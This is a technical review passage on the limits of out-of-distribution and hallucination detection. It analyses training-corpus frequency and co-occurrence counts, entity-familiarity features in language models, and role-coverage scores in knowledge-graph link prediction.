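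Knowing $p$ exactly is an idealisation. In practice, a learning algorithm sees a finite sample of ordinary inputs and no shifted ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues study when such an algorithm can approach the best available detector as its sample grows. The algorithm must do this for every pair of ordinary and shifted distributions in a specified family.

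If the family contains all pairs of distributions, including those that overlap, learning is impossible for any class of scores in which two scores rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. Even without overlap, learning is impossible if the class has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns it can produce, and the number of possible inputs is large by comparison. The AUROC version of this result also requires that, for each possible input, some score in the class ranks it as the most suspicious. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

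The result is more encouraging when the set of possible inputs is finite, such as the combinations in a table with fixed categories. If ordinary and shifted inputs never overlap, learning is possible as long as the class of scores is rich enough to separate every such pair of distributions perfectly. A detector can flag every input absent from its training data, which catches every shifted input. Its false alarm rate is the probability that a new ordinary input is absent from the training data, and this shrinks to zero as the training data grows.

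The false alarm rate may shrink slowly, however. With $k$ possible inputs and $n$ independent observations, the expected rate is at most $k/(en)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. FB15k-237 has about 3.4 million possible pairs of entity and relation, so guaranteeing an expected rate of at most 10% for any distribution would take about 12.5 million observations, but the graph has only 272,115 training triples. Far fewer observations would be enough if a small number of pairs accounted for most of the data.

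Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the requirement by letting the necessary sample size depend on the distribution. Even then, a detector for continuous inputs may be impossible to learn when ordinary and shifted inputs don't overlap. Suppose ordinary inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, except for one forbidden number that the shifted process always produces. A detector can't learn which number is forbidden from any sample of ordinary ones. If it accepts most unseen numbers, it will probably accept the forbidden one, but if it rejects them all, it will flag nearly every ordinary input.

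Learning is possible if ordinary and shifted inputs are always more than a known distance apart. The detector accepts everything within that distance of a training input, so it never accepts a shifted one, and its false alarms become rarer as the sample grows. Garov and Chaudhuri also obtain positive results when the two groups do not overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. Combinations fit the first case. If we number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, any two are at least 1 apart, so a detector that accepts everything within one half of a training input accepts exactly the combinations seen in training.

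### What each impossibility result covers

The results differ in what they hold fixed. Lee's revised bound fixes one shift and the information available to a score, and covers every score built from that information. Zhang and colleagues fix a score and then find a shift on which it fails. Le Lan and Dinh fix the distribution and change its description. The learnability results fix a family of distributions and concern whether one algorithm can handle all of them.

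| Result | What it assumes | What it rules out | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's revised bound | The available features have nearly the same distribution among shifted and reference inputs | Good detection of that shift by any score built from those features | Scores that use other features, such as the combination |
| Le Lan and Dinh | Continuous inputs with a positive density everywhere | A guarantee from density alone that holds in every coordinate system | Discrete probabilities, density ratios and inputs with zero density |
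| Zhang and colleagues | Different inputs share the same score with positive probability | One score that beats chance against every shift | Scores designed for a specified set of shifts |
| Fang and colleagues | Training on ordinary data only, with either possible overlap or a limited class of scores | One algorithm that approaches the best detector for every pair of distributions | Finitely many inputs, no overlap and a rich enough class of scores |
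| Garov and Chaudhuri | Training on ordinary data only, with continuous inputs and no restriction except a lack of overlap | The same, even with a sample size that depends on the distribution | A known gap between the groups, or no overlap and a smooth density |

Of these results, only Lee's bound explains why counts fail on the novel pairs $(a_1,b_2)$ and $(a_2,b_1)$. If the old process could never produce them, a perfect model of whole pairs assigns each a probability of zero and detects them with an AUROC of 1, however we label the components. But we can't establish from 100 training records that the probability is zero. If the old process produced each pair once in 1,000 records on average, both would still be missing from about 82% of samples of 100.

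## Training-corpus counts and familiar names in language models

A language model trains on trillions of tokens instead of 100 records. Some developers publish all of that text, so anyone can count how often a name or a pair of names appears in it. A count of zero is much more informative in a corpus this large. Researchers have therefore tried to use counts to predict when a model will hallucinate, or state something false as if it were fact.

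The score therefore has to separate wrong answers from right ones, rather than shifted inputs from reference inputs. The total-variation bound holds for any two groups, so it still limits how well a score built from counts can separate them.

### QuCo-RAG's two checks

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents and adds them to a language model's prompt. Doing this after every sentence is slow and can bring in misleading text, so some systems do it only when the model seems uncertain. They usually judge this from internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives its own words, but a model can be very confident about an invented name. In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used counts from the training text. They worked mainly with OLMo-2, a family of models whose training text of about 4 trillion tokens is public.

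The system runs its first check before the model answers. It picks out the entities in the question, looks up how often each name occurs in the training text and averages the counts. If the average is below 1,000, it uses the question as the search query to retrieve documents.

In the second check, a small language model turns each sentence the main model writes into knowledge-graph triples. For each triple, the system counts the 1,000-token passages that contain both the head and the tail. If any pair never occurs together, the system searches for the head and the relation, then has the main model rewrite the sentence.

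The first check is a frequency-only score. The second looks up whether the two entities ever appeared together, so it uses their combination but ignores the relation between them. Min and colleagues left the relation out because people can word the same relation in many ways.

In one of the paper's examples, the model must name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title is rare, so the first check triggered a search, and the model correctly named the director as Xawery Żuławski. It then invented a mother, Anna Żuławski. Her name never appears near his in the training text, so the second check triggered another search, which found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

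On 2WikiMultihopQA, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, the smallest OLMo-2 model answered 20.1% of questions correctly without retrieval and 32.7% with QuCo-RAG. The best competing method reached 25.3%. Across three model sizes and two benchmarks, QuCo-RAG led the best competitor by 5 to 12 percentage points. It also helped models with undisclosed training data, for which Min and colleagues substituted the OLMo-2 counts. On 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-5-chat reached 59.7% with QuCo-RAG and 51.0% with the best alternative.

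### Entity counts against pair counts

Min and colleagues also ran the smallest model with each check switched off:

| System | Correct answers | Retrievals per question |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 20.1% | 0 |
| One retrieval for every question | 23.7% | 1.00 |
| Entity-frequency check only | 27.6% | 0.76 |
| Co-occurrence check only | 30.2% | 1.82 |
| Both checks | 32.7% | 2.61 |

They conclude that the co-occurrence check matters more. That fits the argument about combinations, but the two checks were not compared under equal conditions. The co-occurrence check retrieved more than twice as often and used the model's draft, while the frequency check used only the question. The frequency check gained more per retrieval, about 10 points against 5.5.

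Min and colleagues also note that the frequency check beat retrieving documents for every question, and suggest that frequency identifies the questions where retrieval helps most. Their breakdown by frequency makes this doubtful. Always retrieving raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points on questions with average counts above 1,000, for which the frequency check retrieves nothing. Combining the published results so that only questions below 1,000 get documents gives an accuracy of 22.4%, slightly worse than the 23.5% for always retrieving in that breakdown. Some other difference between the two systems probably accounts for most of the gain.

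In the same breakdown, the model without retrieval answered 12.8% of questions correctly when the names in them never occurred in the training text, and 25.9% when they occurred more than 5,000 times on average. Ranking the eight frequency groups from rarest to most common predicts wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.60.

Scoring the same eight groups differently would hardly help. The total variation distance between wrong and right answers across the groups is about 0.19, so the bound limits any score built from them to 0.67, and the best possible ordering reaches only 0.61. Using each name's exact count might work better than using these wide groups.

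The co-occurrence check has a different weakness, which is that it ignores how two entities are related. Min and colleagues took 200 wrong answers from each of the two benchmarks and had another language model mark the false sentences. The check had flagged 52% of these sentences on one benchmark and 47% on the other. In about 60% to 70% of the sentences it missed, the two entities did occur together in the training text, but the sentence stated the wrong relation between them.

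Min and colleagues therefore tried a third check, which searches for the head, relation and tail as one exact phrase. This raised the share of false sentences flagged to 81% and 77%, and the share of correct answers by about 2 points, but it also increased the number of retrievals by 39% to 51%. The sample contained only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many true sentences the stricter check flags just because their exact wording is missing from the training text. Even the ordinary check can flag a true sentence when the training text uses another form of a name, such as "NYC" for "New York City".

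QuCo-RAG can tolerate many false alarms because an unnecessary retrieval does little harm. False alarms would do much more harm in a system that declined to answer whenever a count was zero.

### Counting short sequences of words

Entity counts ignore most of the words in a question. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025; a different Zhang from the one in the previous section) instead counted n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive tokens. They used the RedPajama models, whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training text are public. They counted how often sequences of one to five tokens from the questions, and of one or two tokens from the models' answers, appear in that text, so their counts cover combinations of tokens as well as single tokens.

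The counts were tested on three sets of questions. In TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the model has to answer from memory, while CoQA supplies a passage that contains the answer. In the main analysis, an answer was marked wrong unless it exactly matched a reference answer.

The average log-probability of the model's answer was the best single predictor on all three tests. Counts from the question had an AUROC of about 0.6 on the two memory tests, close to the value for entity frequency in the QuCo-RAG breakdown. They were no use on CoQA, which makes sense because the passage supplies the answer however rare the topic is.

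Counts from the answer had a less simple relationship to correctness. Very frequent answers were often wrong, apparently because they were stock phrases, but among less frequent answers, those with higher counts were more often right. On CoQA, a high frequency for the whole answer was a strong sign that it was correct. That relationship weakened when Zhang and colleagues also accepted partial matches, so it may be partly because short, common answers are easier to match exactly.

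They then trained classifiers to predict errors, first from the answer's log-probability alone and then with counts added. Half of the answers in each test were wrong, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best accuracies were:

| Questions | Log-probability alone | With counts added |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 75.2% |

The first two gains are tiny. The third looks large, but accuracy on NQ-Open varied by 7 to 13 points between repeated runs, and the reported averages are consistent with a test set of only about 33 questions. The larger set of inputs included the log-probability of the question as well as counts, so counts may not account for all of the improvement. Counts also detected some errors on NQ-Open that were not false facts. One branch of a classifier isolated 57 wrong answers, and in the examples shown from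 that branch, the model had only repeated the marker that introduces each question.

Many ordinary questions contain token sequences that are missing from the models' training data. In the NQ-Open questions, 44% of the five-token sequences and 21% of the four-token sequences don't occur anywhere in the 1.3 trillion training tokens. One missing phrase is "asked king to send him". A detector that flagged every unseen five-token sequence would therefore flag a large share of ordinary questions, as Good–Turing estimates would lead us to expect for sequences that long.

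### Frequency and co-occurrence on SCAN

Natural questions mix rare names with unfamiliar combinations, so the two are hard to separate. SCAN, an artificial test, largely avoids this problem. A model has to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The commands use only 13 different words, all familiar after training, so the test commands differ from the training commands only in how they combine the words.

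In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands and tested them on held-out commands. In 13 settings where the networks made a useful number of errors, they measured how well three quantities predicted whether the network would get a command right. The first two were the average training frequency of the command's words and the average number of times its pairs of words occurred together. The third was how much the network's internal representations of those words pointed in similar directions, which they expected to cause interference.

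| Predictor | Range of correlations with a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Word frequency | −0.003 to −0.132 |
| Pair co-occurrence | −0.024 to −0.142 |
| Similarity of internal representations | −0.045 to −0.283 |

All three correlations are weak, although the internal measure was the strongest in 11 of the 13 settings. Surprisingly, commands made of more frequent words were slightly less likely to be handled correctly, so an uncertainty score that rises as word counts fall would rank them backwards. Command length might explain this if longer commands contain more of the common words, but Lu and colleagues controlled for length only when testing their own measure.

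Pair counts did slightly better than word counts in every setting, but the difference was never more than about 0.03. With so few words, nearly every workable pair probably occurs even in the smallest training set. A yes-or-no record of pairs would then be almost the same for every command, and a test command is new because it contains a longer combination. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about pair counts in a sparse knowledge graph, where most pairs are missing.

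Training counts can't account for every error. Lu and colleagues trained another set of networks on identical data, changing only the random seed, and kept 75 that still made enough errors to study. Because the data were identical, any score based on counts ranks the commands the same way for all 75. But on average, a network's own representations predicted its errors slightly better than other networks' representations did, with a mean rank of 42 out of 75, where higher is better and chance would give 38. A small part of what makes a command difficult is therefore specific to each trained network.

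### Features for known and unknown names

A language model can't look up training counts when it answers a question, but it may have learned to recognise which names it has information about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this recognition in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

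One feature was active mainly on names familiar to the model, and another mainly on unfamiliar ones. Both worked for basketball players, films, songs and cities. The first responded to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", the second to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". All the words in the invented titles are common, so these features can't simply reflect word frequency. They depend on whether the combination of words is a familiar name. But if we treat the whole name as one component, they show only whether that component is familiar.

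The features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller chat model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist, but reduced refusals only slightly overall. The unknown-name feature seems to work partly by reducing attention to the name in later parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about it.

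Researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of him, but for Michael Jordan it answered basketball.

This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact isn't. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked about a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't name a paper. The Karpathy error is the miss in the first section's table of four cases, where a common component appears in an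 unsupported combination. This is only one example, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the account of the mechanism is incomplete.

### Where the theorem applies to familiarity

In a language model that processes text from left to right, the internal activity at the end of a name can depend on what came before but not on what comes after. Take the prompts "Marie Curie was born in" and "Marie Curie learned to swim in". A familiarity feature measured at the end of the name has exactly the same value in both, so that value doesn't depend on whether the prompt is about where she was born or where she learned to swim.

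Suppose we collect such pairs of prompts for many people, where the model can answer one prompt in each pair correctly but not the other. The features then have the same distribution in both groups, so by Lee's corollary the AUROC for detecting the prompts it can't answer correctly is exactly 0.5. This holds for any feature measured at that point, whether or not it is related to training counts.

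The match with the theorem is looser for most real questions. In "Who directed *12 Angry Men*?", the relation comes before the title, so activity at the end of the title can depend on it. By the end of any question, the model has processed both the name and the relation. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature at that point, associated with uncertainty, that separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The mistake about Karpathy is only an analogy to the theorem, because the model could have used the relation but gave the familiar name too much weight.

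It's also unclear how closely familiarity follows training counts. Ferrando and colleagues called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, so they didn't measure frequency. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, came closer to measuring it by using Wikipedia page views for 1,200 Polish people and places, along with 240 invented names. A simple classifier using the internal activity of twelve models could separate real names from invented ones in all four model families. Among the real names, its score correlated with page views at 0.28 to 0.57 in models adapted to Polish, but at no more than 0.11 in the others.

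More training text seems to strengthen the link. Further training on Polish raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. But page views are only a rough substitute for training counts, and even a correlation of 0.57 leaves much of the variation unexplained. Brzezinka also asked only who or what each entity was, so the test can't show whether the signal would miss an unknown fact about a familiar name.

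A model that can distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names may still answer questions about the unfamiliar ones. Qwen3-14B separated real from invented names but still answered questions about obscure Polish entities, and it was right only 16% of the time even for the most popular tenth. Of the twelve models, only Gemma-4-12B refused on its own. Adjusting its familiarity signal raised its refusal rate from 24% to 100% on well-known entities and lowered it from 73% to zero on unknown ones.

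Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a similar gap with broader kinds of unanswerable question. They measured how strongly ten models favoured answering over declining just before the first word of a reply. This preference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. Some of the questions came with a passage that lacked the answer. The familiarity of a name couldn't reveal this, so the models must have used other information too. The models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

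A refusal can also depend on something other than whether the model knows the fact. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, 784 questions. Some were about obscure facts from before its training data ended, such as who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The model got two thirds of these wrong and never refused one. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about later events, nearly all of which mention a year. A recent year is probably rare in the model's training text, so the model may have been refusing because the year was unfamiliar. Even then, the year was an unreliable cue, since the model gave wrong answers to another 246 questions about later events.

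## What counting combinations adds and where it stops

The obvious way to fix a frequency-only score is to also count pairs or larger groups of components. How much this can help depends on how much a model's error rate varies between combinations with the same component counts.

### What knowing the relation is worth

In the revised paper, Lee works out the value of extra context for predicting a model's errors. Let $L$ be 1 if the model's answer to a query is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $Z$ be everything a score may use about the entities, and $R$ the relation. The best possible estimates of the error probability without and with the relation are

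$$\eta_Z = P(L=1 \mid Z), \qquad \eta_{ZR} = P(L=1 \mid Z, R).$$

Lee grades these estimates by their Brier score, the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better. Knowing the relation improves it by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(L-\eta_Z)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(L-\eta_{ZR})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\eta_{ZR}-\eta_Z)^2\big].$$

This follows from writing $L-\eta_Z$ as $(L-\eta_{ZR}) + (\eta_{ZR}-\eta_Z)$ and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because $L$ equals $\eta_{ZR}$ on average for every value of $Z$ and $R$. The right side is never negative, so adding the relation can't make the best estimate worse. It helps whenever queries with the same entity features have different error rates under different relations.

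Suppose all queries have the same entity features, and half involve a relation with an error rate of 0.1 and half a relation with an error rate of 0.9. Without the relation, the best estimate is 0.5 for every query, and the Brier score is 0.25. With the relation, the Brier score is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ for both halves.

If the system answers only half of the queries, knowing the relation cuts its error rate from 50% to 10%. If it answers 85% of them, it must include many of the hard ones, and the error rate is 43%. If it answers everything, the relation makes no difference.

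These are the best possible estimates. A model fitted to limited data can do worse with an extra feature than without it.

### The same problem with pairs

Counting pairs does not always reveal a new combination. Suppose each input is a string of three binary digits, and the training data contain 000, 011, 101 and 110, the four strings with an even number of ones, 25 times each. A new process then produces the other four strings, 001, 010, 100 and 111, none of which occurred in training.

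For any two positions and any values in them, exactly one distinct training string matches, because the third digit must make the number of ones even. Every pair of values therefore occurs 25 times in training. All three pairs in an odd string also occur 25 times, so its pair counts are the same as those of every training string. Any score built from pair counts is therefore constant and has an AUROC of 0.5. Counting whole strings separates the groups perfectly, because each even string occurs 25 times in training and odd strings never occur.

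The three pairs in a string identify it completely, so a score that uses the digits themselves, and not only how often each pair occurs, can work out whether the number of ones is odd. But a score that adds up a separate penalty for each pair of values has the same average for odd and even strings, whatever the penalties are.

Williamson (2026), in *Symmetric Bounded Indistinguishability*, describes the general pattern. Two distributions are *k-wise indistinguishable* if they agree on every set of up to $k$ positions. For example, the even and odd strings of $n$ digits are $(n-1)$-wise indistinguishable, but all $n$ digits together distinguish them perfectly. Cryptographers use such pairs to split a secret bit among $n$ people. They draw a string from one distribution or the other, depending on the secret, and give each person one digit, so no group of $k$ or fewer people can learn anything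 about the secret.

Looking at somewhat larger groups may not help much. Williamson studies symmetric distributions, in which a string's probability depends only on its number of ones. If two such distributions over 1,000 digits agree on every set of 500 digits, then by one of the paper's bounds, their total variation distance on any set of 750 is at most about 0.00003. By Lee's bound, no score that uses only those 750 digits could have an AUROC above 0.50003.

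Most real data lack this symmetry, and small groups of features often do reveal a change. According to *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023), interactions among two, three or four components account for most reported faults in software testing. Pair counts can still be useful, even though the parity example shows that they are not guaranteed to detect a change.

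### Larger combinations are mostly unseen

One could avoid the parity problem by counting larger combinations, but they quickly become too rare to count. An input with $k$ features contains $\binom{k}{t}$ combinations of $t$ values. Suppose a table has 20 columns, each with ten equally common values, and the columns are independent. With 10,000 training rows, the numbers are:

| Values per combination | Combinations in one row | Average training count of each possible combination | Unseen combinations expected in a new ordinary row |
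|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 1 | about 1,780 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 0.1 | about 14,000 |

An alarm on unseen triples would flag about 5% of ordinary rows, and an alarm on unseen groups of four would flag practically all of them. Columns in real tables depend on each other, so fewer combinations are possible and the numbers would be less extreme. The number of unseen combinations still rises steeply as the combinations get larger.

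A count of zero is more informative when compared with the expected count. *Beauty and Brains* (Bertens, Vreeken and Siebes, 2015) looks for records whose parts are common but occur together less often than their separate frequencies suggest, such as a Nobel Prize winner who also wins a beauty pageant. A zero is therefore informative for two common drugs, but usually not for two rare ones. Like the likelihood ratios used for images, this comparison removes the part of a score that comes from the components' own frequencies. It doesn't help pair counts in the parity example, because every pair there occurs exactly as often as expected by chance.

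There is some evidence that combination counts can anticipate a classifier's errors, but it is hard to interpret. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a natural measure, the share of combinations in the test data that are missing from training. Cody and Freeman chose the reverse, the share of training combinations missing from a group of test rows, because it had correlated more strongly with error. They compared correctly and incorrectly classified rows in six small datasets, using combinations of two, three and four values. The two groups differed in nearly every case, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the dataset.

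Group size may explain much of this difference. A small group of rows contains few combinations, so it lacks many that appear in the training data. More accurate classifiers make fewer errors and so have smaller error groups, which is consistent with Cody and Freeman finding larger differences for more accurate classifiers.

### A fixed penalty for missing roles

Knowledge graphs allow a more direct test, because each query has a natural pair to count. In Lee's revised experiments, the system receives a head and a relation and predicts the tail. An answer that is not recorded in the graph counts as wrong, even if it is true.

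The score adds 0.5 if the head never occurred as the head of that relation in training, and another 0.5 if the predicted tail never occurred as its tail. It must use the predicted tail because the true one is unknown when the system answers. Lee constructs a case in which a score computed from the true tail detects every error, while the same score computed from the predicted tail does no better than chance. Computing the score from the true tail in an evaluation can therefore leak the answer into the score, even if all the counts come from training data.

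Lee trained DistMult and ComplEx, a related model that can score a triple and its reverse differently, on FB15k-237 and WN18RR. Lee trained each model three times with different random seeds. The resulting predictors were weak, and ComplEx answered only about 10% of the FB15k-237 queries correctly. Lee then trained ComplEx further with a better method, and later repeated the whole procedure on a third graph, CoDEx-S, using a plan fixed in advance.

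Here the AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one:

| Graph | Correct answers, weak ComplEx | Correct answers, stronger ComplEx | AUROC, weak | AUROC, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 10.1% | 44.4% | 0.689 | 0.364 |
| CoDEx-S | 14.4% | 45.6% | 0.729 | 0.430 |
| WN18RR | 37.5% | 45.0% | 0.768 | 0.634 |

On FB15k-237 and CoDEx-S, the score ranked errors fairly well for the weak model but backwards for the stronger one. On the third graph, WN18RR, it became less useful but did not reverse. Since the reversal occurred on two graphs, it is unlikely to be specific to FB15k-237. Its cause is less clear because the continued training changed the objective, the optimiser, the treatment of inverse relations and the amount of training all at once.

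### Why correct answers can lack evidence

The score gives the same penalty to a missing head role and a missing tail role, but the two have very different error rates. The next table gives the average error rates for the possible cases, with the average number of queries in brackets:

| Role missing in training | FB15k-237, DistMult | FB15k-237, stronger ComplEx | WN18RR, stronger ComplEx |
|---|---|---|---|
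| Neither | 84.0% (3,755) | 70.8% (5,259) | 28.9% (705) |
| Head only | 64.5% (1,165) | 29.1% (4,162) | 71.4% (1,356) |
| Predicted tail only | 99.8% (1,904) | 98.8% (400) | 36.6% (321) |
| Both | 98.0% (3,477) | 84.2% (480) | 61.2% (307) |

On FB15k-237, both models are almost always wrong when they predict a tail that never occurred in its role. Errors are less common when the head never occurred in its role than when both entities did. DistMult chose a tail that was new to its role in more than half of its answers, so the tail penalty dominated and the score worked. The stronger ComplEx did so in fewer than 9% of its answers. Most of its other penalties were for heads that were new to their roles, which tend to go with correct answers on this graph.

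This is probably because the two counts measure different things. The tail count is the number of training examples with the same relation in which the proposed answer was correct. If many people in the training data have American nationality, the model can learn from many examples who else might have it. The head count is the number of answers to the query already in the training data. Someone with four recorded professions has a high head count, but the test asks for a fifth, which may be harder to guess.

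Some relations have only one answer per head. Each person has one birthplace, for example, so if the test asks for it, the training data should not contain that person as the head of "born in". The person is missing from that role because of how the test was made, and the birthplace may still be easy to infer from other facts, such as the person's school or nationality.

Earlier work on link prediction supports this account. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020), a comparison of many embedding models, found that tail predictions were nearly always better when more training triples shared the relation and the correct tail. They were often worse when the training data contained more answers to the same query. The evaluation ignored these known answers, so the decline cannot be explained by their outranking the correct one. Both trends were clearest on FB15k and FB15k-237 and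 much weaker on WN18RR, where most queries have no such triples.

On WN18RR, queries with a missing head role are wrong more often, and the weaker trend doesn't explain why. The cause may be one relation, which links a word to a more general one, such as "dog" to "animal". The stronger ComplEx got about 90% of the 1,065 queries for this relation wrong. Many words have only one such link, so these queries probably make up a large share of those with a missing head role.

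Shomer, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Degree Bias in Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, counted how often the tail entity appeared with the given relation and, separately, how often it appeared with all other relations. On FB15k-237, accuracy depended strongly on the first count and, with that count held fixed, hardly at all on the second. Counting the right combination can therefore be much more informative than counting the entity. However, the counts were for the true tail, so the result describes which facts are hard to predict but does not provide a score that a system could compute before answering.

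Treating a missing tail role as proof of an error can also lower accuracy. *Type-Constrained Representation Learning in Knowledge Graphs* (2015) proposed using the entities observed in a role when type rules are missing, but noted that this can exclude valid entities. Lee tried a strict version with DistMult, allowing it to choose only tails seen with the relation in training. Accuracy rose from 10.6% to 25.8% on FB15k-237 but fell from 38.2% to 28.1% on WN18RR. The restriction ruled out every recorded answer for 27.7% of the WN18RR queries, compared with 6.6% on FB15k-237.

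### Averaging over relations

The AUROC of 0.364 on FB15k-237 compares errors and correct answers from all relations together. Only 1.7% of these comparisons involve two queries with the same relation. If $w$ is that share, then

$$\text{AUROC} = w \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{different}}.$$

The result is 0.364 overall, with 0.455 for the same relation and 0.362 for different ones. The score could therefore look bad because missing roles are common in easy relations, even if it ranked errors well within each relation.

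Lee checked this by calculating AUROC separately for every relation with both errors and correct answers, then averaging them with equal weight. The average for the stronger ComplEx was 0.551 on FB15k-237, 0.565 on CoDEx-S and 0.593 on WN18RR. The reversal disappears, but the score is still only slightly better than chance.

But differences between relations don't fully explain the reversal, because the value for comparisons within the same relation, 0.455, is also below 0.5. Relations with many errors and many correct answers count more toward this value, and one relation, people's professions, accounts for more than 40% of the weight. In one of the three runs on FB15k-237, the score was better than chance for 74 relations, worse for 34 and exactly at chance for 29.

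The average that matters depends on how an operator uses the score. An operator who sets one threshold for all queries relies on the pooled ranking, which is reversed. Setting a separate threshold for each relation avoids comparisons between relations, but the rankings within some relations would still be worse than chance.

### Learning how to use the counts

In a fitted model, a missing role does not always have to raise the predicted chance of error. Lee trained logistic regressions to predict whether each answer was wrong, with and without the two role counts. Both versions included the link predictor's confidence, the entity and relation counts, and the relation's identity. Where the predictor was an ensemble of three models, they also included measures of disagreement among its members.

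Lee compared the two versions on 18 prediction tasks. One measure was the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, one ranks the answers from least to most likely to be wrong, finds the error rate among the first answer, the first two and so on up to all of them, and averages these rates. Role counts improved both the AURC and the Brier score in all 18 tasks. The average AURCs for the single models were:

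| Graph and predictor | AURC without role counts | AURC with role counts |
|---|---|---|
| CoDEx-S, weak ComplEx | 0.726 | 0.633 |
| CoDEx-S, stronger ComplEx | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| FB15k-237, stronger ComplEx | 0.245 | 0.240 |
| WN18RR, stronger ComplEx | 0.202 | 0.200 |

The gain was large for the weak predictor and small for the stronger ones, at only about 0.001 for ensembles of the stronger models. When the system answered 85% of queries, role counts reduced the error rate in 17 tasks and left it unchanged in one. For the stronger ComplEx on CoDEx-S, this amounted to about five more correct answers out of 939. When the system answered only half of the queries, role counts slightly increased the error rate for both ensembles of stronger models.

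The consistency across tasks is good evidence that role counts contain information the other features lack, though weaker than 18 independent successes would be, because the tasks come from only three graphs and many share the same queries and models. The practical benefit seems to shrink as the predictor improves, perhaps because a better predictor has already learned which entities suit which relations.

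### Mixing variance with coverage

Lee's original remedy was simpler than a fitted error model. The combined score CAGP is a weighted average of entity variance and coverage. With both scores rescaled, and higher values meaning more uncertainty, it is

$$U_\alpha = \alpha S + (1-\alpha) C,$$

where $S$ is the variance score, $C$ is the score for missing coverage and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The idea was that variance would detect rare entities and coverage would detect novel combinations of common ones. In the original abstract, Lee wrote that any such mixture beats either score alone when both kinds of case are present.

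The revision replaces this with a sufficient condition. Suppose that no reference input lacks coverage, that every novel combination has a coverage score of at least $m$, and that every rare-entity case has a higher variance score than every reference input. Let $D$ be the most by which a reference input's variance score can exceed that of a novel combination. The mixture then has an AUROC of 1 for any weight with

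$$0 < \alpha < \frac{m}{m+D}.$$

Below this limit, the coverage term always outweighs the lower variance of a novel combination. Above it, the mixture can rank novel combinations below ordinary inputs. Lee gives an example in which rare entities and novel combinations each make up half of the cases to detect:

| Input | Variance score $S$ | Coverage score $C$ | Mixture, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Mixture, $\alpha = 0.9$ |
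|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Rare entity | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Novel combination | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Variance alone has an AUROC of 0.5, because it ranks the rare entities correctly and the novel combinations backwards. Coverage alone has an AUROC of 0.75, because it detects the novel combinations but ties on the rare entities. An equal mixture of the two reaches 1. With a weight of 0.9 on variance, the AUROC falls to 0.5, below coverage alone. The limit on the variance weight in this example is $1/1.6 = 0.625$.

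The condition on rare entities is hard to meet, and the frequency signal in the original experiments did not meet it. The condition also assumes that the detector is supposed to flag rare entities. If rare entities are legitimate and the detector only needs to flag novel combinations, coverage alone is perfect under the other assumptions, so adding variance can't improve it.

A detector can also find both kinds of case without a weighted average, by flagging an input if either signal exceeds its own threshold. QuCo-RAG similarly retrieves documents when either of its two checks fails. Lee's original labels followed exactly this kind of rule, so applying the same rule would give an AUROC of 1 on a test where Lee reported 0.986 for CAGP.

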